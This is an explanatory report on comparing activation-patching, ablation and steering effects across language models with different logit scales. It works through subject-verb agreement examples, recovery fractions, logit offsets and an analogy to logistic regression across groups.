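# Comparing intervention effects across language models with different logit scales

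## What an intervention measures and why its scale matters

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks produce their outputs, often intervene on a model by changing an internal state while it runs and measuring how much the output changes. A large change counts as evidence that the state matters for the behaviour. This inference is fairly safe within a single model, but less so when researchers repeat the intervention in a model a hundred times larger, or from another developer, and ask whether both results reflect the same mechanism. Models differ in how widely they spread the scores behind their probabilities, so a 2-point change may be half the gap between two words' scores in one model and a tenth of the gap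 in another.

The example here is subject-verb agreement. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give models the opening "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for the verb "are", and compare it with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The right answer is clear, the two openings differ by one letter, and even quite small models get it right.

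### From the hidden state to a probability

All the models discussed here are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Each layer in turn adds to that vector. The vector at the last token after the last layer is the final hidden state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call it the readout, because the next-token prediction depends on the input only through this vector. Most models compute the logits from it in just two steps.

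First, the final normalization divides the vector by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed, learned weight, so the result has roughly the same length regardless of the input. The model then applies the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the normalized vector by the row for "are", coordinate by coordinate, and sums the products to get a single score, the logit of "are". It computes every other token's logit in the same way. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

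Suppose that after "The keys on the cabinet" a model gives "are" a logit of 14 and "is" a logit of 11 (invented numbers, as are all those for this sentence pair below). The logit difference is 3. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

p(are) / p(is) = e¹⁴ / e¹¹ = e³ ≈ 20

So "are" is about 20 times as probable as "is". The natural logarithm of those odds, the log odds, is 3, the same as the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to the method, therefore treat the logit difference and the difference in log probabilities as one metric. Other tokens don't affect this metric, so the log odds can still be 3 when a model expects "in" rather than any verb and gives both verbs little probability.

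Since each logit is the product of the normalized final hidden state and a fixed row of the unembedding matrix, the difference between two logits is the product of that state and the difference between their rows. The unembedding direction for the pair is this row difference with the normalization's fixed weights folded in. Moving the final hidden state along it raises the logit of "are" relative to that of "is". *MetaSteer* (2026) similarly treats the log-probability gap between two candidate tokens as linear in the final hidden state. The gap is strictly linear only in the normalized state, because the normalization's divisor also depends on the hidden state, but this barely changes the direction. For tasks with two fixed answers, in thirteen models with uncapped output logits, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the directions that raise one answer relative to the other in different sentences and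 found an agreement of at least 0.9996, where 1 is perfect. The divisor does affect how much a push of a given length changes the gap.

### Clean runs, corrupted runs and interventions

Researchers call the run on the original sentence the clean run and the run on its counterpart the corrupted run. Suppose the corrupted run, on "The key on the cabinet", gives "are" a logit of 11.5 and "is" a logit of 13.5, a logit difference of −2. Swapping the whole input then moves the logit difference from 3 to −2, and this distance of 5 is T, the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz count a shift toward the verb that the new sentence calls for as positive, so T is +5 here whichever sentence comes first.

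An intervention changes part of a model's internal state rather than its whole input. Ablation overwrites a state with zeros, or with its average over many texts, to see what breaks. But a state carries many things at once (that the text is English, that a noun has just ended), and ablation removes them all. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one sentence, saves an internal state, then runs the model on the other sentence and overwrites the matching state with the saved one. The patch can then affect the output only through what differs between the sentences, which here is the number of the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run to test whether the state suffices to restore "are". Noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the model needs the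 state to keep "are". The two tests can give different results. If a later component responds only when two earlier ones both carry the plural, restoring either of them alone does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour.

Finally, steering adds a vector to the state. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes the result as h + mΔh, where h is the state, Δh the steering vector and m the strength, and fits the log odds as a function of m. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both ablation and steering on Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. One feature, a component of the state isolated by an auxiliary network, is normally active on certain subject nouns. Removing it makes singular verbs less likely, and adding it to nouns where it is normally absent makes singular verbs more likely. With another feature, lowering its value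 turned prompts singular more easily than raising it turned them plural, so the effect can depend on the direction of the change even within one model.

In each case, the intervention effect is the change in the output measure, which here is the logit difference. If the researcher patches the entire final hidden state, the effect is exactly T, because the output depends on nothing else. Patching a single layer at a single word usually produces a different effect.

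The term "total effect" has a second meaning in this literature that is easy to confuse with the first. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) divides the probability of the wrong verb form by that of the right one and defines the total effect as the relative change in this ratio when the subject's number is changed. For a single sentence, this equals e^T − 1. In simple sentences such as "The athlete confuses", the average total effect ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 depending on the size of GPT-2. A sentence with a value of 1,000 has a T of 6.9, and one with 5,000 has a T of 8.5, so a fivefold difference in this measure is a difference of 1.6 in log odds. The researchers expected larger models to show larger total effects, but they did not find this. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb, the two smallest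 models had the largest total effects. A model's T therefore has to be measured in that model, because it can't be inferred from the parameter count.

### The claim that two models share a mechanism

Suppose a researcher moves a hidden state in a small model along the unembedding direction for "are" against "is", and the model's preference shifts toward "are". She repeats this in a large model, using that model's own direction, and the preference shifts the same way. She would like to conclude that both models use the same mechanism.

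If a researcher intervenes on the final hidden state, she learns very little. The direction is constructed from the output matrix to raise the logit of "are" relative to "is", so pushing along it will have that effect in any model with this kind of output. The result is informative if she intervenes at an earlier layer, where the rest of the network has to carry the change through to the output, or if the direction comes from somewhere other than the output matrix.

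Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, makes this more informative kind of claim. In six models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, he extracted a single axis that governs subject-verb agreement from the hidden states of a late layer. Reflecting the state through this axis switches the verb between singular and plural. For "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Unlike the unembedding direction, the extracted axis passed his tests of being both necessary and sufficient for agreement.

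The intervention raised the log odds of "are" over "is" from about −2.1 to about 4.3, a change of roughly 6.5 (anywhere from 6 to a little over 7, because the probabilities are rounded). This is a large change in behaviour. Whether it is large for this model depends on how much the log odds change when the sentence itself is made plural, which cannot be calculated from the four probabilities.

Schiffman's comparison between models avoids the problem of differing logit scales because it uses two measures that would not change if one model's logits were all doubled. One is the probability that a model scores a plural prompt as more plural than a singular one, which fell from between 0.81 and 0.93 to below 0.10 after the reflection. The other is the correlation between models' positions along the axis, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 across families. These measures are decent evidence that a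 similar variable exists in all six models, but they don't show whether it has the same weight in each.

### How far, and what share

Researchers often use one number to measure both how far the odds moved and what share of the model's own preference the component carries. The table shows how these two measures can differ. In each row, a researcher patches one component in the corrupted run. The large model's logit differences are twice the small model's in this example.

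| | Clean logit difference | Corrupted logit difference | Total effect | Effect of the patch | Odds multiplied by | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | +3 | −2 | 5 | 2 | 7.4 | 40% |
| Large model, weak component | +6 | −4 | 10 | 2 | 7.4 | 20% |
| Large model, strong component | +6 | −4 | 10 | 4 | 55 | 40% |

The small model matches the weak component when we compare raw changes and the strong component when we compare shares, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

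The raw change has the advantage of meaning the same thing in every model. A change of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 in both GPT-2 and a model with 32 billion parameters, and predicting whether an intervention will flip the verb requires this number and the starting logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also argue for logit differences from the architecture. The final hidden state is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so a component can easily add 1 to the logit difference but cannot easily multiply it by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where it started. This is a good reason to prefer logit differences for comparing components within a model, but it does not show that equal additions play equal roles in two models, because the sums they contribute to may differ greatly in size.

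The natural measure of a component's role is its share, the effect divided by the total effect T. Tanyel and Ayvaz report effects this way, as multiples of T, and the recovery fraction common in patching studies is based on the same idea. A share requires a total effect to divide by, so Tanyel and Ayvaz kept only the combinations of model and task where T was reliably above zero. Equal shares do not establish a shared mechanism, because two components can each carry 40% of a preference and compute it differently. Tigges and colleagues argue that the algorithms behind several simple tasks tend to recur across model sizes. Their evidence is the kinds of attention heads involved, which a ratio cannot show. Comparing shares can support or undermine one part of the claim that a mechanism is shared, namely that the component matters as much in one model as in the other. This report calls an effect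 conserved if it passes such a comparison under limits fixed in advance.

### What the softmax leaves free

Logits are only partly arbitrary, so it is only half right to treat them as a unit to be standardized away before any comparison. The arbitrary part is the offset they share. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies each term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels and leaves every probability unchanged. This offset can be very large. In Pythia-160m, Tanyel and Ayvaz found logits near 840, while the median total effect across their tasks works out at a little over 4. One can therefore infer almost nothing about that model's preferences from a single logit, and Heimersheim and Nanda call the use of single logits as a metric "somewhat unprincipled" for this reason.

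Multiplying every logit by a constant, however, does change the model's predictions. Doubling the logits doubles every logit difference and so squares the odds. If "are" was 20 times as probable as "is", it becomes about 400 times as probable. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the loss rises on text where the old odds were about right, so training counteracts such a change. The spread of a model's logits, its logit scale, is thus a real property of the model and part of how confident it is. Dividing by the logit scale removes this information about behaviour, which may be appropriate for a question about shares but not for one about odds.

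The strength of a steering vector has an arbitrary unit. If every layer of a model wrote vectors twice as long into the hidden state, the normalizations would divide out the factor of two and the model's predictions would barely change. But a steering vector of fixed length would be half as large relative to the hidden state, so steering two models with vectors of equal length may not test them equally. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports this problem in practice. It builds a direction from each model's own output matrix and uses it to make a Qwen model refuse questions about invented entities and a Llama model make up answers about them. Using only 15 invented and 15 real entities per model, it concludes that the direction carries over but "the scale must be recalibrated per model."

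Two interventions can also move the logits equally, measured over the whole vocabulary, yet change the prediction by different amounts. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds changes of equal length to the final hidden state of ten models and recomputes the normalization each time. Changes along the directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least moved the logits several times less than the comparison changes did. But per unit of logit movement, they changed the prediction more in 83 to 93% of documents, depending on the model. The log odds of two named tokens avoid this problem because they refer to a specific pair of predictions.

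Most of the evidence on these questions comes from five families of models with public weights. EleutherAI's Pythia is the most useful for questions of size because it has models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 training checkpoints for each. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, comes in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and remains the field's standard test case. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models appear here mostly at sizes between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 models mostly at 1, 3 and 8 billion. Google's Gemma 2 comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. As *Gemma 2* (2024) describes, it squeezes its final logits into a fixed range before the softmax, so its logit differences depend on a step that the other four families lack.

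## What rescaling does to each measure

Suppose a researcher copies a model and doubles every entry in the copy's unembedding matrix. The copy has the same attention heads and hidden states as the original and chooses between "is" and "are" in the same way, but its logits are twice as large. If a measure of an intervention's effect differs between the two models, the difference is due to the logit scale alone.

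Chatbot users often rescale logits by changing the temperature setting, without thinking of the result as a new model. This setting controls how random the generated text is by dividing every logit by the chosen number, so the doubled copy is the original at a temperature of 0.5. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) covers the mathematics of this operation, and several of its results apply here.

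In general, suppose the copy replaces each logit z with az + c, where a is the ratio of the two logit scales, which is positive, and c is the common offset, which can be any number.

### Logits, logit differences and log-probabilities

A single logit becomes az + c, so it depends on both a and c. Subtracting its values in two runs doesn't reliably remove c, because each run can have its own offset. If a patch raises every logit by 5, the logit of "are" rises by 5 but the model's predictions stay the same. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how later layers compensate for an ablated one, uses the centred logit, which is a token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Centring removes c in every run but leaves a.

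The logit difference also loses c:

(a·z_are + c) − (a·z_is + c) = a(z_are − z_is)

Rescaling multiplies every logit difference, and every change in one, by a. It raises the odds to the power a, so measures based on the odds change much more. The total effect used by Finlayson and colleagues equals e^T − 1 for a single sentence and becomes e^(aT) − 1 in the rescaled copy. If the logits were 23% larger, a sentence's total effect would rise from 1,000 to about 5,000. A modest difference in logit scale could therefore, in principle, produce a fivefold gap like the one they found between sizes of GPT-2.

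A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

log p = z − log(sum of all e^z)

Adding c to every logit raises both terms by c, so it cancels. The factor a does not come out as cleanly. Mattei and Loureiro show that rescaling raises every probability to the power a and then divides by the sum of these powers so that the total is 1 again. This gives

log p′ = a·log p − log(sum of all p^a)

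The last term depends on the whole distribution, which differs from run to run, so rescaling can increase or decrease the change in a log-probability rather than simply multiplying it by *a*. But the last term is the same for every token within a run, so it cancels when we subtract one token's log-probability from another's. A researcher who can see only a model's log-probabilities can therefore still calculate its logit differences exactly.

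### Saturation near 0 and 1

For probabilities, it is easiest to assume that "are" and "is" share all the probability between them. With m for the logit difference, the probability of "are" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and in the copy it is 1 / (1 + e^(−am)). With a = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.997.

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a small shift d in the logit difference changes the probability by about p(1 − p)d. The curve is steepest at p = 0.5, where a shift of 0.1 moves the probability by 2.5 percentage points. At p = 0.99 or p = 0.01, the same shift moves it by only 0.1 points, so the probability saturates near p = 0 and p = 1. The log-probability has a slope of 1 − p, so it saturates only near p = 1.

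Heimersheim and Nanda show both effects in GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patch successive layers, a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 produces a jump in the probability of the right answer. In later layers, the probability and the log-probability both level off and can't reflect much further gain in confidence.

When the right answer's probability is already near 0, measuring effects in probability can hide components that work against that answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that make the right name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the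 prompt by swapping a name, they detected both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability. We would expect this if "Mary" has little probability in the corrupted run, because restoring a harmful head can't lower it much further. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, they detected both heads with either measure.

In the rescaled copy, the small shift d becomes ad, and the probability changes by about p′(1 − p′)ad, where p′ is the copy's probability. Increasing a makes the shift larger but the slope p′(1 − p′) flatter. The probability change grows with a as long as the copy's logit difference is below about 1.5 in either direction, which means that its preferred verb has less than about 82% of the probability. Beyond that point, increasing a further makes the change smaller. A larger logit scale can therefore raise or lower the probability effect of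 the same intervention, depending on how confident the model was before rescaling.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has the same problem. It measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the clean run's by averaging the log ratio of clean to new probability over all tokens, weighted by the clean probabilities. It uses only probabilities, so c has no effect. For two tokens and a small shift d, the divergence is about ½p(1 − p)d². Rescaling multiplies d² by a² but changes p(1 − p) in the opposite direction.

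### The recovery fraction

The recovery fraction expresses the effect of a patch as a share of the distance between the corrupted and clean runs:

R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Zhang and Nanda always divide their logit-difference effects in this way, so 0 means no improvement on the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery. They don't divide their probability or KL effects. For an ablation, we can replace m_patched with the ablated run's logit difference, and then 1 − R is the share of the distance that the ablation removes.

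The offset c has already dropped out of each m. In the copy, every m is a times as large:

(a·m_patched − a·m_corrupted) / (a·m_clean − a·m_corrupted) = R

The common factor a cancels, so R is exactly the same in the original and the copy.

R also removes any constant bias towards "are", which adds the same amount to m in every run and so cancels in both subtractions. A model with a clean difference of 4, a corrupted difference of −2 and a patched difference of 1 has an R of 0.5, and so does a model with 10, 4 and 7. In the second model, "are" has the higher logit in all three runs, even after "The key on the cabinet". We therefore cannot tell from R alone whether an intervention changes the verb.

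Other measures are also unaffected by rescaling. If an ablation reduces the clean difference from 4 to 1 in the model and from 8 to 2 in the copy, both lose 75% of it. This fraction measures the loss relative to a difference of zero, where both verbs are equally likely, whereas R measures it relative to the corrupted run. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either one. A researcher can also count how often an intervention changes which verb the model ranks higher. Since a is positive, rescaling never changes the sign of m, and as Mattei and Loureiro point out, it keeps all the tokens in the same order. This count is crude, though, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such measures can miss components that contribute substantially but don't change the ranking on their own. In the example here, the count would be zero for both models despite the 75% loss.

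### One ablation in two models

This example uses invented numbers, and "are" and "is" again share all the probability. Model A has logit differences of 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the ablated run. Model B is model A with every logit doubled, so its differences are 8, −4 and 2. The table gives the effect of the ablation on four measures, both raw and divided by the distance between the clean and corrupted runs on the same measure.

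| Measure | Effect in A | Effect in B | Share of distance in A | Share of distance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit difference | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drop in probability of "are" | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Drop in log-probability of "are" | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A researcher who compares raw logit differences will conclude that the component matters twice as much in B as in A. One who compares probability drops will conclude that it matters about half as much, and one who compares shares of the logit difference will find no difference. B is a copy of A with a different output scale, so only the last conclusion is right about whether the component plays the same role in both models.

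The other figures are still correct descriptions of the models' behaviour. The ablation divides the odds of "are" by about 20 in A and by about 400 in B. It lowers the probability of "are" by 25 percentage points in A but by only 12 in B, because B starts at 99.97% and is still at 88% afterwards.

The share cancels the scale only for the logit difference, because only the logit difference is proportional to a. In the two right-hand columns, dividing the probability drop by the full probability distance gives 0.29 in A and 0.12 in B, and the relative gap is even wider for the KL divergence. Researchers who report "percentage of performance recovered" therefore need to specify the measure, because a percentage based on probabilities still depends on the logit scale.

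B's smaller probability drop is also specific to this example. If the ablation had moved the logit difference to −1 in A and −2 in B, the probability would have dropped more in B (0.88) than in A (0.71). As the logit scale grows, nearly all the probability goes to the verb with the higher logit, so the drop approaches 0 if "are" still has the higher logit after the ablation and 1 if the other verb does.

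The small-shift formula doesn't work here either. At A's clean probability of 0.98, the slope is about 0.018, so the formula gives a drop of about 0.05 for a shift of 3, which is a fifth of the true drop. The formula uses only the starting slope, but the slope increases as the ablation brings the probability closer to 0.5.

### What the proof assumes

The factor a cancels in R only if it is the same in the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The constant c can differ between runs because it drops out of each one separately. If an ablation makes a model less confident, a is smaller in the ablated run than in the other two and no longer cancels. The output must also be linear, with the softmax acting directly on the logits. Gemma 2 doesn't meet this condition because its final logit cap compresses large logits more than small ones. Even when both conditions hold, R is of little use if the clean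 and corrupted runs are so similar that the denominator is near zero.

To average over prompts, Tanyel and Ayvaz divide the average effect over all test pairs by the average T, which gives more weight to pairs with a large T. If a model has one scale for all prompts, this ratio, like R, does not depend on the scale. But if the scale varies between prompts, those with widely spread logits count for more, and only the average of the fractions calculated separately for each pair stays exactly the same. However, a single prompt with a tiny T can dominate that average.

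The most important assumption is that the second model is a rescaled copy of the first. Real models also differ in other ways, but a constant difference in logit scale still can't explain a difference in their recovery fractions, though it could explain a difference in their raw logit changes or probability drops.

### The same problem in logistic regression

Social scientists have a similar problem with logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It models the log odds of "yes" as a weighted sum of explanatory variables, and each weight, or coefficient, is the change in the log odds when one variable rises by one unit. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, fitted such models to the promotions of 301 male and 177 female biochemists at American universities. Each additional article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for the men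 and 4% for the women. Allison proposed an explanation for this difference other than men getting twice the credit for the same work.

Suppose that each scientist has an unobserved propensity for promotion, y, and is promoted when y passes a threshold:

y = α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + σε

The x's are measured variables such as the number of articles, ε stands for everything unmeasured, and σ is the size of that unmeasured part. The data show whether y passed the threshold but not by how much, so y has no natural unit. Logistic regression sets the unit by giving the unmeasured part a fixed size, so it estimates α/σ rather than α. If unmeasured factors matter more for women, σ is larger for them and all their coefficients are smaller, even if an article has the same effect for both sexes. Allison thought this plausible because women's careers were more varied at the time, and all the women's coefficients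 were smaller than the men's. When he allowed σ to differ, he estimated it to be 26% lower for men, and he no longer found significant evidence that any of the underlying effects differed between the sexes (p = 0.13).

Mood's *Logistic Regression* (2010) shows how large this distortion can be. In her simulations, leaving out a variable with a coefficient of 2 reduces the estimated coefficient of another, unrelated variable from its true value of 1 to 0.61. In linear regression, leaving out an unrelated variable wouldn't bias the estimate.

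The factor 1/σ, like *a*, multiplies all the coefficients in a group equally, so it can't reverse a sign, and it cancels when we divide one coefficient by another from the same group. Allison's correction relies on this. If we assume one variable has the same true effect in both groups, the ratio of its two coefficients gives the ratio of the two σ's, and we can put all the other coefficients on a common scale. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, replies that the method can have serious problems and should not be used routinely. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, add that such corrections only move the doubtful assumption to another part of the model.

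Dividing by T raises this objection only under some interpretations of the result. A researcher who interprets it as a share of each model's own preference assumes nothing about how T compares between models, because she has measured T in each. If she interprets it as the raw effect corrected for scale, she assumes that T would be equal in both models if their scales were equal. This is Allison's assumption again, and the researcher would need evidence for it.

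The analogy is limited because a researcher can observe more in a language model. In Allison's case, nobody can measure σ because y is hidden. Mood finds that dividing coefficients by the estimated spread of y helps when comparing models fitted to the same sample, but not when comparing groups, because the unexplained variation in each group remains unknown. In a language model with public weights, anyone can read the logits and compute their spread. A patching experiment also has no omitted variable, because the researcher runs the same prompt twice and changes only one state. If the logit difference moves by 6 in one model and 3 in another, those are the actual changes in log odds.

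Kuha and Mills argue that Allison's problem exists only for researchers who want to know about the hidden variable y. Those who care about the yes-or-no outcome itself can compare log odds between groups without any correction. Of the 84 articles they examined that cited Mood and analysed a yes-or-no outcome, none explicitly distinguished the two questions. Interpretability researchers face a similar choice between using log odds to study behaviour and using shares to study a component's role.

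The average effect on the probability, which Mood discusses, does not solve the problem for language models. It hardly changes when a researcher leaves out an unrelated variable. Mood considers it normally sufficient for questions about a whole population, though she finds other measures more appropriate for effects on individuals. In one of her examples, adding an unrelated variable raises a coefficient from 0.63 to 1.00, while the average effect stays at 0.14. The effect is stable because both regressions describe the same people with the same outcomes. Models A and B make different predictions, so their probability effects also differ.

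This literature's warning about pooling groups does apply to patching experiments. Kuha and Mills give an example in which a treatment doubles the odds of success among men and among women, but multiplies them by only 1.86 in the two groups combined. The measured effect shrinks in the same way when a researcher averages probabilities over prompts before computing log odds. For example, if two prompts have logit differences of 3 and −3 and an intervention adds 2 to each, the average probability of "are" rises from 0.50 to 0.63, a change in log odds of only 0.54. Averaging the logit differences gives the correct change of 2. The size of this error depends on how much the logit differences vary across prompts, so averaged probabilities can show a difference between models even when the intervention shifts every prompt's logit difference by the same amount in both.

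## Measured logit norms and spreads in models of different sizes

The available measurements provide little evidence that larger models have more widely spread logits. If they did, raw logit changes would tend to look larger in them even when the mechanisms were the same. The largest logits that Tanyel and Ayvaz report in fourteen models belong to Pythia-160m, one of the smallest, and seem to consist almost entirely of a common offset. In the best measurements of the spread itself, it increases by only a few percent from the smallest to the largest model of a family. However, these measurements cover only ten models, none with more than 3 billion parameters.

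### The norm of a logit vector

Researchers usually report the size of a model's logits as a norm. They square the logits of all the tokens, add up the squares and take the square root. The result mixes the common offset with the spread. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

norm² = V × (mean² + standard deviation²)

The mean logit measures the offset, and the standard deviation measures the spread. Of the two, only the spread affects the probabilities.

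| | Logits of "are", "is", "in" | Mean | Standard deviation | Norm | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14, 11, 8 | 11 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 0.950 |
| 829 added to every logit | 843, 840, 837 | 840 | 2.4 | 1,455 | 0.950 |
| Mean removed, spread doubled | 6, 0, −6 | 0 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 0.998 |

Adding 829 to every logit makes the norm 75 times as large and leaves all three probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the mean from the original logits and doubling their spread cuts the norm by more than half but raises the probability of "are". So we can't tell from the norms alone which of two models has more widely spread logits. The norm also depends on vocabulary size. If the mean and standard deviation stay the same, a vocabulary four times as large doubles the norm.

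### Large offsets in small Pythia models

The shifted example imitates Pythia-160m, in which the logits of the answer words lie near 840. Tanyel and Ayvaz noticed these large logits while checking their arithmetic. They computed each quantity in two ways and required the results to agree within the rounding error expected for logits of that size. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 840 are 0.00006 apart, but each logit is a sum of 768 products, and the errors can add up. The tolerance for an intervention effect in this model was therefore 0.31 log odds, the widest of any model they tested and about a fourteenth of the model's median total effect of a little over 4. The actual discrepancies were far smaller than the tolerance.

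Rounding would be a serious problem at lower precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use to save memory, neighbouring numbers near 840 are 4 apart. A true logit difference of 3 would be stored as 0 or 4, so a researcher who stored this model's logits in bfloat16 could lose most of the differences she wanted to measure. She could avoid this by subtracting the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row before running the model, which removes the offset without changing any probability. Subtracting the mean logit after rounding wouldn't recover the lost differences.

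The answer words are only a few tokens, but a second study suggests a large offset over the whole vocabulary. In *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, Tarawneh (2026) added random noise to the weights and inputs of the linear layers in four GPT-2 and five Pythia models to find the noise level at which next-token accuracy halves. The theory predicts this level from a model's sensitivity, which is the size of the change in the logits divided by their original size, per unit of noise. Measuring both sizes as raw norms gave erratic results. Compared with the same calculation on mean-centred logits, the sensitivity was three to six times lower in the two smallest Pythia models (70 and 160 million parameters) and almost three times higher in GPT-2 medium.

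A large offset would produce the low values, because it increases the norm of the original logits and so makes any relative change smaller. The raw logits change at least as much as the centred ones, so a raw sensitivity three to six times lower than the centred sensitivity means that the centred norm is at most a third to a sixth of the raw norm. In GPT-2 medium, where the value is high, the noise must have changed the offset proportionally more than the spread, because the raw sensitivity always lies between the relative changes in the two. An offset can therefore bias a comparison of raw norms in either direction.

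According to the theory, the sensitivity multiplied by the tolerated noise should be roughly the same in every model. With raw norms, this product varied by two orders of magnitude. Tarawneh then measured the change with the KL divergence, which ignores any common offset, and the product was between 1.01 and 1.13 in all four GPT-2 models. Removing the offset explains only part of this improvement, because the KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens with almost no probability, whereas a centred norm counts every token equally. Not all nine models fit the prediction, however. The product was still 3.7 in Pythia-410m, which Tarawneh cannot explain, and the two smallest Pythia models responded so irregularly, even to noise of 0.2%, that the theory does not apply to them.

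### Growth of the offset during training

The offset can become this large because almost nothing in training keeps it small. For each prediction, the training gradient pushes the correct token's logit up and all the others down by amounts that sum to zero, so simple gradient descent leaves the average row of the unembedding matrix unchanged. Most developers instead use Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Common and rare tokens have gradients of very different sizes, so after this division the updates no longer sum to zero and the average row drifts. The mean logit is the dot product of this average row and the normalized final hidden state, so it can drift too.

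Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, followed this drift over long training runs. They trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power for that size. The logit norm grew more with longer training and with higher learning rates, which set the size of each update. It grew far less when they replaced Adam with momentum gradient descent in only the output layer. Higher learning rates might also explain the offsets of the small Pythia models, since developers commonly train small models at higher rates, but none of these studies tests that explanation.

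In exact arithmetic, a drifting offset changes neither the predictions nor the gradients, so it causes trouble only through rounding. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives the example of one token with a logit of 128.5 and ten tokens with logits of 128. The first token has a probability of 0.142, but if its logit is rounded to 128, the probability falls to 0.091. In much smaller models, with 28 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the logit norm grew regardless of the output layer's precision. The runs with a 16-bit output layer eventually broke down, while those with a 32-bit one stayed stable for all five random seeds even though the norm grew.

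Developers have several remedies for this instability, and they affect the offset and the spread differently. Stollenwerk and colleagues compared them in models of five sizes, from 16 to 221 million parameters, each trained at seven learning rates:

- Weight decay shrinks the output weights slightly at every step. It helped only a little, and the mean logit still ran away at high learning rates.
- The z-loss adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the logarithm of the softmax denominator. It keeps the mean logit in check, but at a negative value. If all the logits were equal, the penalty would vanish when each was about −10.8, the negative logarithm of the vocabulary size of 50,304.
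- Centring subtracts the average row from the unembedding matrix after every step. The mean logit is then exactly zero, while the standard deviation and the probabilities remain as they were.

They also tested a logit cap like Gemma 2's. To compare stability, they averaged, over the seven learning rates, how far the final loss was above the best loss. For the largest models, this average was 0.41 without any remedy, 0.25 with weight decay, 0.11 with the z-loss and 0.06 with centring. They warn against reading much into small differences, because the breakdowns are partly random.

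For comparing released models, the side effects matter more than this ranking. The OLMo 2 models, for instance, were trained with the z-loss, and many others were not. A difference in mean logit between two families may therefore reflect only how their developers dealt with instability, and this difference also affects the raw norm. The standard deviation is safer to compare because centring doesn't change it, and the z-loss and weight decay changed it only slightly in these experiments.

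### Spread during training and across sizes

Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, provide the most useful figures on spread. They ran ten models from four families on ten books, sorted the logits at each position from highest to lowest and fitted a line to the top 2,000:

logit of the token at rank r ≈ μ − α log r

An offset changes μ but not the slope α, and multiplying every logit by a constant multiplies α by the same constant. The slope therefore measures the logit scale among the more likely tokens. With a slope of 1.5, the tenth most likely token's logit is about 3.5 below that of the most likely token, making it about 30 times less likely.

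| Family | Parameters | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | 1.43, 1.41, 1.49, 1.49 |
| Pythia | 410M, 1B | 1.65, 1.70 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 1.63, 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B | 1.56, 1.66 |

The largest GPT-2 model has 12 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its slope is only 5% steeper. In the other families, the larger model's slope is 2 to 7% steeper. There may be a slight upward trend, although GPT-2 with 355 million parameters has a lower slope than the smallest GPT-2. A 5% difference in scale would change a raw effect of 2 log odds to 2.1, so it could hardly explain a twofold difference in effect between two sizes of GPT-2.

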